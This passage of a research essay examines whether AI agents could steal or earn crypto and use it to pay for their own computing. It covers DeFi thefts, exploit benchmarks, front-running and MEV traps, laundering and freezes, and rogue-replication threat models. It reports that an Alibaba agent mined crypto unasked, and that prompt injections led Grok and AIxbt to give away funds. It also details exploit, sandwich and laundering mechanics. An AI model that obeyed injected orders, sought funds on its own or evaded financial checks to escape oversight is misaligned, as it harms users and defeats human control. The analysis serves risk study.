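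Thieves took almost $600 million from two DeFi projects in April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *AI-hacking threat pushes $130 billion crypto sector to the brink*. Investigators widely believe that groups linked to North Korea were responsible.

Drift Protocol, a derivatives exchange, lost over $280 million. Drift said the attackers had spent months posing as a trading firm to gain its contributors' trust, then tricked employees into authorising harmful transactions. They also invented a token and faked its trading history so that Drift would accept it as collateral. Kelp DAO lost almost $300 million in an attack on a bridge, software that connects blockchains.

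Nick Carlsen, a former FBI analyst now at the blockchain forensics firm TRM Labs, told Bloomberg he strongly suspected the attackers had used AI to plan both thefts. "This is all stuff North Korea never used to do," he said. Other researchers told Bloomberg they infer AI use from how sophisticated an attack is and how hard its target was to find.

Meir Dolev of Cyvers, another blockchain security firm, has replied that public forensic proof is limited. The blockchain records what a program did, but usually doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote it. Experienced thieves may also have improved through practice or hired new people. The smart contract benchmarks don't measure the kind of deception used on Drift's staff, so high scores on them are little evidence that AI was involved in that theft.

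The number of DeFi thefts is somewhat better evidence. It almost doubled from March to April, to a record, and most of the thefts were small. Cheap automated searches would produce many small thefts, but a single month's jump could have other causes.

Many of the people making these claims have a financial interest in them. TRM Labs sells blockchain investigations, and other firms quoted by Bloomberg sell audits or monitoring, so they benefit when customers fear thieves who use AI. Auditors such as OpenZeppelin, which sells human audits, benefit from showing that AI can't replace them. One of the researchers behind the 110 failed attempts also works for a security company, BlockSec. The benchmark results are easier to check than the claims about the April thefts, because several of the teams published their data.

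### The flood of bug reports

AI is also helping people find and report flaws. Ng (2026), in *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*, writes that the bounty platform HackenProof received about 6,100 reports a month in the third quarter of 2026, 2.4 times as many as in December 2025. At its rival Immunefi, submissions in the first nine months of 2026 were 136% higher than a year earlier. Several platforms date the turning point to February 2026, when more capable models such as Claude Opus 4.6 came out.

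Some of the additional reports describe real flaws, but many are wrong or repeat earlier reports. HackenProof said in October that AI handhandles 70% of its reports without human help. If that share applied to the third quarter, people had to read about 1,830 reports a month, fewer than the roughly 2,540 that arrived in December. HackerOne, another platform, began verifying researchers' identities. The developers of Firedancer, software for the Solana blockchain, now require researchers to destroy one unit of Solana's currency for each report they want considered for a reward.

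AI audits have a similar problem with false alarms, and they miss many flaws. When Peng and colleagues repeated EVMbench, the best agent detected 47.5% of the flaws, and the score did not count false alarms. The researchers recommend using agents for a first check and leaving the harder judgements to human auditors. In EVMbench's own experiments, agents' exploit score rose from 65.2% to 95.7% when people gave them hints.

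Defenders also have to repair the flaws they find without breaking the contract. In Huang and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro's repairs stopped 98.9% of the attacks, but only 1.1% of the repairs also kept the contract working for ordinary users, because most of them blocked everyone. GPT-5.5 did better, but produced a working repair in only 23.4% of cases.

### Does cheap scanning favour attack or defence?

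A thief needs to find only one flaw in a contract, while its owner has to find them all. If a contract has three flaws and an agent has an independent 47.5% chance of finding each, the agent would find at least one 86% of the time but all three only 11% of the time.

*When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026) notes that defences that rely on specially trained models don't work when attackers choose their own models. Good models are also cheap. In Huang and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36.6% at exploiting flaws for $0.37 per case, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42.3% for $4.45.

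However, Gervais and Zhou's calculation underestimates what defenders gain from scanning contracts they own. An owner who finds a flaw saves the whole amount at risk, while a bounty hunter gets 10% of it. The owner can also scan before anyone deposits money, and so doesn't have to race attackers to find the flaw. If one contract in 1,000 has a flaw that a thief would otherwise exploit, and a $3 scan reliably finds it, scanning is worth the cost for any contract that will hold more than $3,000, which is half the attacker's break-even point of $6,000.

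False alarms can reverse this advantage. If each scan also wastes $100 of a programmer's time on false alarms, the owner's break-even point rises from $3,000 to $103,000. A thief's agent can discard false alarms automatically by testing each attack on a copy of the blockchain. An owner's agent can do the same, at least for simple flaws, and report only the attacks that work.

Once a contract is in use, its owners need to find flaws before thieves do. In half of the cases Gervais and Zhou could measure, the flaw had existed for more than 24 days before the theft. They estimate that scanning with o3-pro as soon as the flaw appeared would have produced a working exploit before the real attacker did 46.5% of the time, compared with 21% if the scan started a week later. Thieves mostly searched without AI agents in the period studied, so owners will probably have less time in the future.

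Over several years, cheap scanning should favour owners who scan their new contracts. Once they have fixed everything a model can find, thieves with the same model have few flaws left to exploit. Older contracts are in more danger because each new model may find flaws that earlier ones missed, and many of these contracts can't be repaired. Of the 541 exploited contracts that Huang and colleagues collected, only 153 let developers replace the code. Owners of the rest could at best pause the contract, if it allowed that, or warn users to withdraw their money. Sometimes the owner can't be reached. Xiao and colleagues found no way to contact the developer of one of the two faulty contracts and got no reply from the developer of the other. Users of that second contract kept their money only because an anonymous volunteer moved it out before a thief did.

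## Would rival bots take the profit first?

An agent that finds a flaw in a smart contract still has to get its transaction onto the blockchain before anyone else takes the money. On Ethereum, rival programs can often read a transaction while it waits for confirmation and copy it or trade around it.

### The public waiting area

When Ana sends a transaction, her software normally passes it to a few computers on the network, which pass it on to others. The transaction stays in the mempool, a waiting area that anyone can read, until someone puts it in a block. Blocks are 12 seconds apart, which is often long enough for a program to work out what the transaction will do.

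Whoever assembles the next block decides which waiting transactions go in and in what order, and users can offer a tip for an early place. Suppose a faulty contract will pay 10 ether to the first person who requests it, and Ana sends a request with a tip of 0.01 ether. In what traders call front-running, a bot copies her request, replaces her address with its own and offers a tip of 0.02 ether. The assembler earns more by putting the bot first, so the bot gets the 10 ether and Ana gets nothing.

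Maximal extractable value (MEV) is the profit available from choosing which transactions go into a block and in what order. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Phil Daian and colleagues, 2019) coined the term, when the M stood for "miner" because miners assembled the blocks. The paper examines bots that kept raising their bids to get ahead of each other. If two bots had copied Ana's request, they could have kept outbidding each other until the miner received almost all of the 10 ether. The paper also warns that a very profitable block could tempt miners to rewrite recent blocks and take the profit themselves, making the whole blockchain less reliable.

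### A sandwich trade

A bot can also profit from a transaction without copying it. In a sandwich trade, the bot buys a token just before the victim does and sells it just after. Suppose the victim wants to buy A with 100,000 B, in a pool that holds 1,000 A and 1,000,000 B and keeps the product of the two amounts constant. Without interference, the victim would get 90.9 A. The table ignores fees.

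| Step | B in the pool | A in the pool | Trader receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | |
| Bot spends 50,000 B | 1,050,000 | 952.4 | 47.6 A |
| Victim spends 100,000 B | 1,150,000 | 869.6 | 82.8 A |
| Bot sells its 47.6 A | 1,090,300 | 917.2 | 59,700 B |

The bot gains about 9,700 B, and the victim gets 8.1 A less than they would have otherwise. The bot doesn't need to estimate what A is worth, because it owns A only while one other trade goes through.

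Victims can protect themselves by setting the minimum they will accept. If this victim insists on at least 90 A, the bot can spend only about 5,300 B before the victim's trade fails, and its gain drops to about 1,100 B. But a limit this tight also makes the trade fail whenever the price moves by 1% for ordinary reasons.

### A rescue that failed

In *Ethereum is a Dark Forest*, Robinson and Konstantopoulos (2020), of the investment firm Paradigm, describe trying to take unprotected money. Someone had accidentally sent tokens worth about $12,000 to a Uniswap contract, where anyone could withdraw them. Nobody had touched the tokens for about eight hours, and Robinson wanted to return them to their owner.

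He was worried about generalised front-runners, bots that copy any kind of profitable trade. Such a bot takes a pending transaction, replaces the addresses with its own, and tests the copy privately. If the copy would make money, the bot sends it with a higher tip.

The rescuers therefore used two transactions, one to activate a contract they had written and one to withdraw the tokens through it. If both went into the same block, a bot that tested only the withdrawal would see it fail. However, the service they used to send transactions rejected the withdrawal because it looked as if it would fail. After several more attempts they got careless and let the withdrawal go into a later block. By then the contract was active, so a copy of the withdrawal would work, and someone took the tokens within seconds.

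The tokens were already unprotected in public, but they were at greater risk once somebody tried to take them. An AI agent that finds a flaw could have the same problem, because sending its attack may reveal the flaw to every bot that watches the mempool.

### Bots that imitate attacks

Thieves can make copying harder by putting the attack in a contract that accepts instructions only from its owner, so a bot that copies the thief's instruction to the contract gets nothing. *The Blockchain Imitation Game* (Qin, Livshits and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool called APE that gets around this defence. APE runs the pending transaction, traces what each contract does, and automatically writes replacement contracts that send the profit to the imitator.

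"The Blockchain Imitation Game" calculates that APE, a tool that copies profitable pending transactions, could have made $148.96 million on Ethereum and $42.7 million on BNB Smart Chain in the year to July 2022. Those hypothetical profits come from copying many kinds of transactions, not only thefts. If several people had run such a tool, they would have bid against each other, and thieves would probably have stopped sending attacks through the mempool. But the study shows that an imitator can copy an attack without finding the flaw or understanding why the attack works.

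Defenders who see a theft in the mempool can also copy it, take the money first and give it back. Qin and colleagues suggest that validators, the computers that confirm blocks, could do this in real time.

### Builders, relays and proposers

Ethereum replaced its miners with validators in September 2022. Each block has one proposer, a validator whose turn it is to add it, but most proposers now buy the block ready-made. According to Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms*, more than 92.5% of blocks came about this way in December 2025. The sale works as follows:

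1. Searchers, the people or firms that run the bots, look for opportunities in pending transactions. They send builders bundles, which are groups of transactions in a fixed order, and offer to pay for a place.
2. Builders combine bundles and other transactions into a complete block and bid for the proposer's acceptance.
3. An intermediary called a relay checks the blocks and tells the proposer the highest bid, but keeps the contents secret.
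4. The proposer signs a commitment to the block, and only then does the relay reveal what is in it.

The secrecy protects searchers from proposers, who could split up a bundle if they saw its contents early. A sandwich bot's bundle is meant to go through in full or not at all, because if the bot buys and the victim's trade doesn't follow, the bot may be stuck with tokens it can't sell at a profit.

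### Traps for the bots

In April 2023 the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno took about $25 million from three traders' bots by doing this. CoinDesk's *How 2 Brothers Allegedly Cheated a Noxious-But-Accepted Ethereum Practice for $25M* (2024) reports that they had set up 16 validators and picked bots that lacked certain checks. When one of their validators was due to propose a block, they sent eight bait transactions that offered to buy rarely traded tokens. The bots prepared to buy the same tokens first and resell them right after.

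The brothers' validator then signed a commitment with two fields set to zero, which made the block invalid. The relay didn't check those fields and revealed the block's contents. The brothers assembled their own block, which kept the bots' purchases but replaced the bait with sales of the same tokens. The bots had paid about $25 million for tokens that were now almost impossible to sell. The brothers' validator paid a penalty of about 1 ether, according to UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in alleged $25 million Ethereum fraud case* (2026).

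American prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud and conspiracy in 2024. Their first trial ended in November 2025 without a verdict. NDTV's *US Judge Declares Mistrial In MIT Grad Brothers' $25 Million Crypto Fraud* reports that, according to one juror, the jury agreed on the facts but struggled to apply the law. Prosecutors wanted a second trial. At a hearing covered in DL News' *Court dispatch*, they argued that, according to its specifications, the software was meant to stop validators from changing blocks. The brothers' lawyers compared the case to Eisenberg's and pointed out that nobody had agreed to any terms of service.

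Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers on 16 November 2026. She found that a transaction in the public queue is not a promise that it will go into a block, and that the false fields hadn't deceived the relay, because it never checked them. She called Ethereum a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". Protos' *Code is Law* notes that she didn't decide whether the brothers had acted morally or broken other laws.

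In 2021, the developer Nathan Worsley published a simpler trap, a token called Salmonella. It worked normally for its owner, but when anyone else traded it, the contract delivered only 10% of the tokens while recording a full delivery. The owner could offer to buy some as bait for sandwich bots. A bot that paid for 47.6 tokens would receive fewer than 5, and the owner could then collect what the bot had put into the pool.

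Attackers are still trapping the bots. In June 2026 someone drained about $7.5 million from jaredfromsubway.eth, the best-known sandwich bot. Protos' *MEV bot JaredFromSubway.eth loses $7.5M to approvals honeypot* describes how the attacker offered the bot small, real profits on fake tokens over 97 blocks. While making these trades, the bot gave the attacker's contracts permission to spend its genuine coins. It never withdrew the permissions, and the attacker eventually used them all at once.

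An AI agent that rehearsed its trades on a copy of the blockchain could have caught Salmonella by checking how many tokens it actually received. It could have caught the 2026 trap by also checking for permissions left over after each trade. A rehearsal would not have revealed the brothers' plan, because they changed the block after the bots had committed to their trades. A bot's owner could have foreseen that only by imagining a proposer willing to break the usual practice and pay the penalty.

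### Private routes

Users and thieves can both avoid the mempool by sending transactions directly to builders or through a service that passes them on privately. *Expanding Mempool Perspectives*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that about 35% of all transactions were private when it was written. The share is much higher for trades, where exposure is riskier. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy*, a post with data from March 2026, reports that 85% of trades on decentralised exchanges, and 95% of their volume, were private.

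A private route would have protected the $12,000 rescue from bots that only watch the mempool. The sender still has to trust whoever runs the route, because a builder can read the transactions it receives. Some builders reduce this risk by running their software in secure hardware designed to hide pending transactions even from its operator. *Boost+* (2026) reports that about 25% of Ethereum's block building uses such hardware.

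Choosing a builder also means trading off secrecy and speed. An agent that sends its attack to a single builder shows it to fewer people but has to wait until that builder wins a block. If the builder wins half of all blocks, the average wait is two blocks, or 24 seconds. If it wins 2% of them, the average wait is 50 blocks, or ten minutes, and someone else might take the money in the meantime. The shorter wait is one reason large builders tend to stay large.

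### Who gets the money

*The State of Ethereum Block Building since 2024, Part II* (Rosenmayr and Samadi, 2026) estimates that validators received $1.36 billion from blocks and builders kept $404 million between the start of 2024 and the summer of 2026. These figures measure MEV only roughly, because they include tips on ordinary transactions, leave out what searchers kept, and count money that builders later refunded to their suppliers.

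One firm, Titan, builds about half of all blocks but takes 80% to 85% of what builders keep. It can do this because some of its suppliers send their transactions to nobody else. If every builder has the same transactions, paying 1 ether in total, competition pushes their bids to the proposer close to 1 ether, and the proposer gets nearly everything. But if Titan also has transactions that pay another 0.5 ether and that its rivals can't see, it can win by bidding slightly over 1 ether and keep almost 0.5.

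Zhang and colleagues found 75 such exclusive sources between September 2023 and August 2025, which supplied 71% of builders' revenue from trading. They conclude that the system's design leads to concentration. Rosenmayr and Samadi are less concerned, because suppliers do switch builders. When Titan's main rival, Beaverbuild, moved to a shared system called BuilderNet, several of its large suppliers left, mostly for Titan. Rosenmayr and Samadi's firm has invested in Titan's parent company, so they have a reason to describe Titan's lead as fairly won.

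A profitable kind of MEV comes from price differences between Ethereum and ordinary crypto exchanges. *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (2025) found that three searchers with ties to top builders dominated this trade. It also requires capital and carries some risk, since a price can move before the trader completes both the purchase and the sale.

Sandwich trading is open to more people but now seems to pay very little on average. A public dashboard listed $4.75 million of sandwich profits on Ethereum for 30 days up to March 2026. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy* traces about $4.7 million of this to errors in three trades. In one, the victim spent $1.44, but the dashboard reported a profit of $1.79 million because it did not account for a token's 90% fee on every transfer. The bot actually gained $1.22 and paid the same amount in transaction fees.

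Without the three errors, the average profit falls from about $76 per sandwich to under $1. All the bots together would have made roughly $50,000 in the month, while paying $1.4 million in fees and tips. The post appeared on the forum of Flashbots, which runs a private route and may have an interest in showing that sandwiching does little harm. It also corrected only three trades, so other mistakes could remain. Still, we would expect profits to be low when many bots bid for the same opportunities.

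### What an AI newcomer would face

Given these figures, routine MEV is a poor way for an AI agent to earn its first money. The agent would have to win thousands of small contests against firms that have fast connections, capital and private arrangements with builders. Becoming a builder would also be expensive, because new builders often pay proposers more than a block is worth in order to gain market share. Around September 2025, builders lost money on 70% to 82% of blocks.

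A language model may also take several seconds to decide what to do, which is a long time when blocks are 12 seconds apart. But it could write an ordinary program in advance to make those decisions, as human searchers do. The agent can also rent servers and run its own connection to the network, which might have kept the 2020 rescuers' transaction from being rejected.

An agent can't learn from old training data which bots are active today, how much they bid or which builders they use, but it can learn much of this by watching, since every confirmed transaction and its payment is public. It can also experiment, as the person who trapped jaredfromsubway.eth did by feeding the bot small trades, which showed how it responded to each one. Programs that follow fixed rules should be easier to study this way than human traders, although their owners can change the rules without warning. Deals between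 searchers and builders are harder to observe, and Rosenmayr and Samadi could only infer them from where each searcher's payments ended up.

A thief has better prospects with a flaw nobody else knows about, and finding one matters more than reacting a few milliseconds faster. The thief has to win only once, and can rehearse the attack and send it privately. The main danger is a leak, or a rival who finds the same flaw independently. If two thieves want the same $20,000 from a contract and bid against each other for a place in the block, the winner may have to give most of it to the builder and proposer, whereas a thief who alone knows of the flaw may need only a small tip.

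### What the exploit tests leave out

Tests of AI agents on smart contracts mostly leave out this competition. In SCONE-bench and EVMbench, and in the tests by Gervais and Zhou, Huang and colleagues, and a16z crypto, nobody can copy the agent's transaction or outbid it. Gervais and Zhou's break-even calculation allows for a rival who finds the flaw first, but not for one who copies the attack while the transaction is waiting to be processed.

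The dollar totals from these tests are therefore a better measure of the amount at stake than of what an agent would have kept. But rivals don't always win. Real attackers took money from every contract in SCONE-bench under live conditions, although some may have been imitators. One of the new flaws that Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 found stayed open for four more days before a thief used it, so the agents would have had time to use it first.

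Researchers could measure the effect of competition by adding it to the simulation. They could run an imitation tool like APE alongside the agent, let it read everything the agent sends to the mempool, and count only the money the agent keeps. They could also let the agent pay to send transactions privately, with some chance of a leak. This would test both whether agents can write an attack and whether they try to hide it.

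## Could an AI keep and spend the money?

An agent that is first to take the money from a faulty smart contract receives tokens at a blockchain address. It can't pay for office space with tokens, and most cloud computing companies won't accept them. To buy these things, the agent needs an off-ramp, a service that converts crypto assets into bank money or goods.

### From the wallet to a bank account

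Suppose an agent has swapped its stolen tokens for $20,000 in a stablecoin and wants dollars in a bank account. Several firms and authorities could get in its way:

1. The stablecoin's issuer can block the agent's address, after which the tokens can't move.
2. Tracing firms such as Chainalysis, Elliptic and TRM Labs follow the money from address to address and label those linked to the theft. They can't stop a payment themselves, but exchanges and issuers use their labels.
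3. A government can put the address on a sanctions list, and firms under its laws must then refuse to deal with it.
4. The exchange that swaps stablecoins for dollars has to check its customers' identities in most countries, and it can hold a deposit that comes from a labelled address.
5. The bank that receives the dollars also checks identities, and it can ask where the money came from.

If the agent earned the $20,000 honestly, the first three matter much less, because no victim has reported a theft. The identity checks still apply. An agent has no passport, so it needs a person or company to hold the account, and the account holder can then keep the money.

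Marino and Juels note that some exchanges and stablecoins enforce identity rules poorly. Exchanges also have a reason to be lax, since they earn most of their revenue from transaction fees. John Griffin, a finance professor who studies the flow of scam money, told ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, that exchanges lose a big source of revenue if they remove criminals. Binance's research arm estimated that police and private firms seized or froze about 11% of illicit crypto volume in 2025, according to Digital Today. Critics dispute how Binance calculated this, and the company has an interest in making crypto look safe, but even by its estimate, about 89% was not seized or frozen.

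Sanctions are awkward to apply to an AI because they are written for people, organisations and their property. In November 2024 an American appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not sanction the unchangeable smart contracts of Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where coins came from, because nobody can own those contracts. An AI's wallet differs because somebody or something has the key, but the Treasury might still have to say whose property the wallet is.

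### What a freeze does

A stablecoin is a smart contract that records how many tokens each address holds. The issuer can add an address to a blocklist without the holder's key or consent, and the contract then blocks transfers from that address.

Tether, the largest stablecoin issuer, froze about $3.3 billion at 7,268 addresses from 2023 to 2025, according to the compliance firm AMLBot. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, froze about $109 million at 372 addresses over the same period. Both totals predate the theft from the crypto exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. Circle froze more than $1.1 billion of USDC after that theft, ten times its total for the three years.

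Circle, which issues USDC, can freeze stolen tokens more easily than it can return them. Coin Insider's *DOJ Seeks $1.1B USDC Forfeiture Linked to Binance Hack* explains that Circle can block USDC but can't move it out of a thief's address. The US Justice Department has asked a court to declare the money forfeit. If the court agrees, Circle will issue the same amount of new USDC to the government. For now, the frozen tokens sit at 36 addresses on 18 blockchains.

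BitGo, which issues a smaller stablecoin called USD1, can move frozen tokens without the holder's consent. Jeong reports in *Binance claws back first slice of $6.3 billion it lost* that in early December BitGo sent Binance $27.8 million from a wallet the thieves controlled. This was the first stolen money Binance got back.

### Bybit and Binance

The Binance theft was the largest in crypto history, at about $6.3 billion. The FBI blames it on the North Korean group that took about $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026). North Korea denies taking part.

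After the Bybit theft, its chief executive, Ben Zhou, published several tallies of where the stolen money was. The figures below come from Haqshanas's *Bybit CEO* (2025), Digital Money Box's *Bybit* and Bitcoinist's *Only 3.84% Of $1.4 Billion In Hacked Crypto Frozen, ByBit CEO Reveals*. The Binance figures are the reported dollar amounts divided by $6.3 billion.

| Theft | Date of count | Frozen | Returned | Trail lost |
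|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bybit | 4 March 2025 | 3% | Not given | 20% |
| Bybit | About 20 March 2025 | 3.5% | Not given | 7.6% |
| Bybit | April 2025 | 3.8% | Not given | 27.6% |
| Binance | 30 October 2026 | About 47% | 0 | Not given |
| Binance | 26 November 2026 | 45% | 0 | Not given |
| Binance | Early December 2026 | About 45% | 0.4% | Not given |

The main reason for the difference seems to be what the thieves took. From Bybit they took about 500,000 ether, which has no issuer to freeze it. From Binance they took a large amount of stablecoins, which made up more than $2.3 billion of the roughly $3 billion frozen by the next day, The National reported. The authorities also responded faster in the Binance case. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion* (2026), the US Secret Service says it identified and froze funds within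 minutes of the theft.

Tracing money is also much easier than stopping it. In April 2025, investigators could still trace 68.6% of the Bybit money, or about $960 million, but couldn't freeze it. The share they had lost track of fell in March, presumably because they found some of it again, and later rose. A thief therefore can't be sure that hidden money will stay hidden.

Counts of the frozen Binance money vary a little, probably because they include different things. In mid-November the Justice Department said more than $2.7 billion had been frozen and courts had allowed it to seize or restrain over $1.2 billion of that, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Майже половину активів, викрадених під час хакерської атаки на Binance, вдалося заморозити*. By 23 November the department's figure was over $2.9 billion, but that covered money frozen, seized or returned with American help. On 26 November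 Reuters put the amount frozen by issuers at about $2.85 billion. By any of these counts, the thieves still have well over $3 billion, more than twice what they took from Bybit.

### What courts can do about bitcoin

Binance obtained a worldwide freezing order for $6.5 billion from a court in Abu Dhabi, where its main regulator is based. Nairametrics' *Binance secures $6.5 billion court order to recover assets stolen* (2026) reports that Binance's lawyers keep a public list of addresses that have held stolen assets, with about 26,000 entries so far.

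On 1 December the lawyers served the court's papers on the thieves by sending a tiny amount of bitcoin, with a short notice attached, to each of 23,444 addresses. Altcoinlog's *Binance serves court order on hackers through Bitcoin dust* (2026) points out that this doesn't lock any of the coins. More than 22,000 of the addresses were already empty. Nineteen others still held 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $1.1 billion at that week's price, and only someone with the keys can spend them.

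The notices are meant for everyone else, since an exchange that later accepts coins from a listed address will find it hard to claim it didn't know they were stolen. Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026), an AI-written article, reports that the court has also given companies and others who hold stolen assets six weeks to hand them over. Orders like these work on people with something to lose, such as a licence or a bank account, but North Korea's hackers have nothing like that at stake, and neither would an AI that nobody owns.

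### What the thieves needed people for

Moving the money has become largely automatic. Elliptic counted about 90,000 transactions across more than 27,000 wallets, 16 blockchains and some 55 services, according to Infobae's *Hackers norcoreanos usan plataformas cripto poco conocidas* (2026). An AI agent could probably manage transactions on that scale.

Some of the services involved have refused to screen transactions. Two days after the theft, the FBI asked crypto firms and the operators of THORChain, an exchange run by a network of computers, to block the thieves' addresses. THORChain says it doesn't censor transactions or check identities. Howcroft's *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* reports that more than $600 million of the stolen money has gone through THORChain, although that figure may count some funds twice. Bloomberg's *Hackers Behind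 $300 Million Crypto Theft Now Laundering Loot* (2026) reported that the thieves who stole from Kelp DAO in April 2026 also used it.

But swapping one token for another doesn't produce cash. Elliptic says that the launderers have not yet cashed out the great majority of the money, and that they still need someone, such as a broker who trades outside the exchanges, to help them do it. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs expects the laundering to take months or years. He adds that North Korea needs only a fraction of the haul for the theft to be worthwhile, since the total is about a sixth of the country's estimated annual output.

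People also played a part in the break-in. The thieves got in through the laptop of a Binance engineer who had installed a doctored copy of an AI coding tool in June. In September, attackers posed as recruiters. The exchange's own systems then approved the withdrawals. Experts who spoke to The National saw no sign that the thieves had used AI.

North Korea has advantages that an AI acting alone would lack. White (2026), in *It's always North Korea*, writes that the country is behind almost every crypto theft of this size, so it has had years of practice, and its hackers live where foreign police can't arrest them. It can also wait for years, and a broker who cheats it has reason to be afraid. A broker who kept an AI's money would run little risk, because the AI could hardly go to the police or send someone to threaten him. The Binance case shows that large sums can get past the checks, but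 these advantages make it weak evidence that an AI could do the same on its own.

The FBI and a dozen companies worked through the night for $6.3 billion, but they won't do that for $20,000, so a thief who takes little may escape notice. This matters for AI agents because most of the flaws they found in new contracts were worth a few thousand dollars.

### How much computing would the money buy?

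An AI may not need cash if it can buy what it wants with crypto. It would probably want computing most, since it can't act without chips to run on. If we assume a GPU rents for $2.50 an hour, renting one for a year would cost $21,900, though actual prices vary with the chip and the seller.

| Source of money | Amount | GPUs it would rent for a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's surplus from searching 2,849 contracts | $218 | 0.01 (about 87 hours of one GPU) |
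| Shorting small companies after bad news, for a year | $120,000 | 5 |
| First bZx attack | $350,000 | 16 |
| What Sable's 2,000 GPUs would cost | $43.8 million | 2,000 |

A large model may need a server with eight GPUs to run one copy, which would cost about $175,000 a year at this price. The short-selling strategy wouldn't cover that, even if it still worked. The fictional AI Sable would have needed $43.8 million, which is far more than any AI agent is known to have made by trading or theft, but only about 1.3% of what the Binance thieves still have.

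The AI also needs a seller willing to deal with it, and large cloud companies usually want a named customer with a payment card. Marino and Juels describe networks that host agents on many independently owned computers, so that no single company can switch the agent off. Often only the agent's program would run there, while the language model it uses would run in the data centre of the model's developer, who can close the agent's account. The developer can't do this if the agent runs on a stolen copy of the model or one whose weights are public, but then the AI has to pay for the GPUs itself.

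### Agent wallets and x402

Developers are making it easier for agents to pay. The American exchange Coinbase offers AgentKit, a set of tools that lets an agent manage a wallet, with the slogan "every AI Agent deserves a wallet". Visa, Mastercard and Stripe have products that let agents buy things through ordinary payment networks, but with these the agent spends its owner's money from an account the owner opened.

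Coinbase also launched x402, an open standard for paying websites in stablecoins, in 2025. It takes its name from the code 402, "payment required", which the designers of the web reserved decades ago and hardly anyone used. A purchase works as follows:

1. The agent asks a website for something, such as a set of share prices.
2. The website replies with the code 402, a price (for example one cent), and an address to pay.
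3. The agent signs a payment with its key and sends the request again with the signed payment attached.
4. The website, or a company that does this on its behalf, checks the signature and collects the stablecoins. It then sends the data.

The buyer doesn't need an account, a card or a name. That makes sense for a one-cent purchase, because an identity check would cost far more than the item. But a seller who accepted $10,000 for computing this way would know only the buyer's wallet address. The stablecoin's issuer, which can freeze the buyer's tokens, would be almost the only remaining check.

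An agent can also pay people. Marino and Juels argue that smart contracts make it easier for strangers to work together, because the contract pays out automatically when the work arrives. A programmer could write code for an anonymous agent without trusting it, as long as a contract can test the code. But a contract can't check most kinds of work, such as collecting a parcel, so either the agent or the worker has to trust the other, or both have to trust a third person.

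### Agents that have held money

The best-known agent with its own wallet is Terminal of Truths, a chatbot that posts on social media. In 2024 someone gave it some of a new memecoin called GOAT, and after the bot promoted the coin, its holding was worth more than $1 million, according to Marino and Juels. GOAT's total value was briefly over $1 billion, but the price has since fallen by more than 90%. The case shows that an AI can attract money by being entertaining, but not that it can keep the money without a person's help, because the bot's creator, Andy Ayrey, looks after the wallet.

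Marino and Juels have added newer cases to their paper since first publishing it in July 2025. An agent called Lobstar Wilde sent someone tokens worth $450,000 instead of a $100 tip. Another, AIxbt, followed a command planted by an attacker and handed over about $100,000 in ether. In the most worrying case, a research agent at the Chinese company Alibaba started mining cryptocurrency without being asked. This at least hints that an agent may seek money without instructions, as Bostrom predicted.

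The theft from Grok's wallet in May 2026 also shows how easily an agent can lose money. Bankr, a service that lets people trade by posting on X, automatically creates a wallet for every account that interacts with it, and had created one for Grok, xAI's chatbot. An attacker posted a message in Morse code, which Grok translated in a public reply. The translation was an order to transfer tokens, and Bankr's bot carried it out, sending the attacker about $200,000 worth, according to The Insider. Bankr had once blocked orders in Grok's replies but left the block out of a newer version.

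Bankr's developer said the attacker had returned 80% of the money. The Merkle reports that about two weeks later an attacker got into 14 Bankr wallets and took at least $170,000, which Bankr promised to refund. The founder of the security firm SlowMist thought this theft also exploited the trust between Grok and Bankr's bot.

Grok and Lobstar Wilde both lost money by giving it away, not through a freeze or an identity check. A bank can often reverse a mistaken transfer, but on a blockchain the sender depends on the recipient to return the money. An AI that wanted to keep its money for years would have to resist every attempt to trick it into sending the money away, while attackers could keep trying and would need to succeed only once.

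### Tests of whether an AI could support itself

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built the RepliBench benchmark in April 2025 to measure whether AI agents could copy themselves and keep running without human help. It has 86 tasks in 20 groups, which cover obtaining money and computing power, copying the model's weights, and continuing to run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested, had a better than even chance of success in 15 of the 20 groups when given ten attempts at each task, and in 9 groups when the institute used only the hardest versions of the tasks. The models could rent computers from cloud companies but struggled to pass identity checks.

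That weakness has probably shrunk. In December 2025 the institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that two newer models succeeded in more than 60% of its self-replication tests, which included simplified identity checks. It still thought a real attempt would be unlikely to succeed, because the AI would have to complete many steps in a row without anyone noticing. An agent with a 90% chance of completing each of ten steps would complete them all only 35% of the time. At 98% per step, it would succeed 82% of the time, so modest improvements in reliability could quickly make success likely. The agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 suggest that newer systems are already good at some of the steps, though breaking into a company doesn't show that an agent could keep paying rent for a year.

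*The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, a November 2024 paper from METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, examined whether AI agents could pay for their own computing. Clymer, Wijk and Barnes saw no decisive barrier to a large population of agents doing so, once models are capable enough and someone has leaked or released their weights. One of their examples is fraud in which criminals impersonate a company's managers or suppliers by email. They estimated that AI agents with 5% of that market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. At $2.50 an hour per GPU, $200 million would rent about 9,000 GPUs for a year.

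The 5% is an assumption that doesn't account for how victims would react. Companies that received many more fake invoices would start checking them by telephone. The proceeds of email fraud also start out in bank accounts, where the thief immediately faces identity checks. Since METR's analysis, x402 has made it easier to spend crypto without a bank, but the Binance case has shown that issuers can freeze billions within a day. It isn't obvious which change matters more for an AI that steals modest amounts.

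### "Know your agent"

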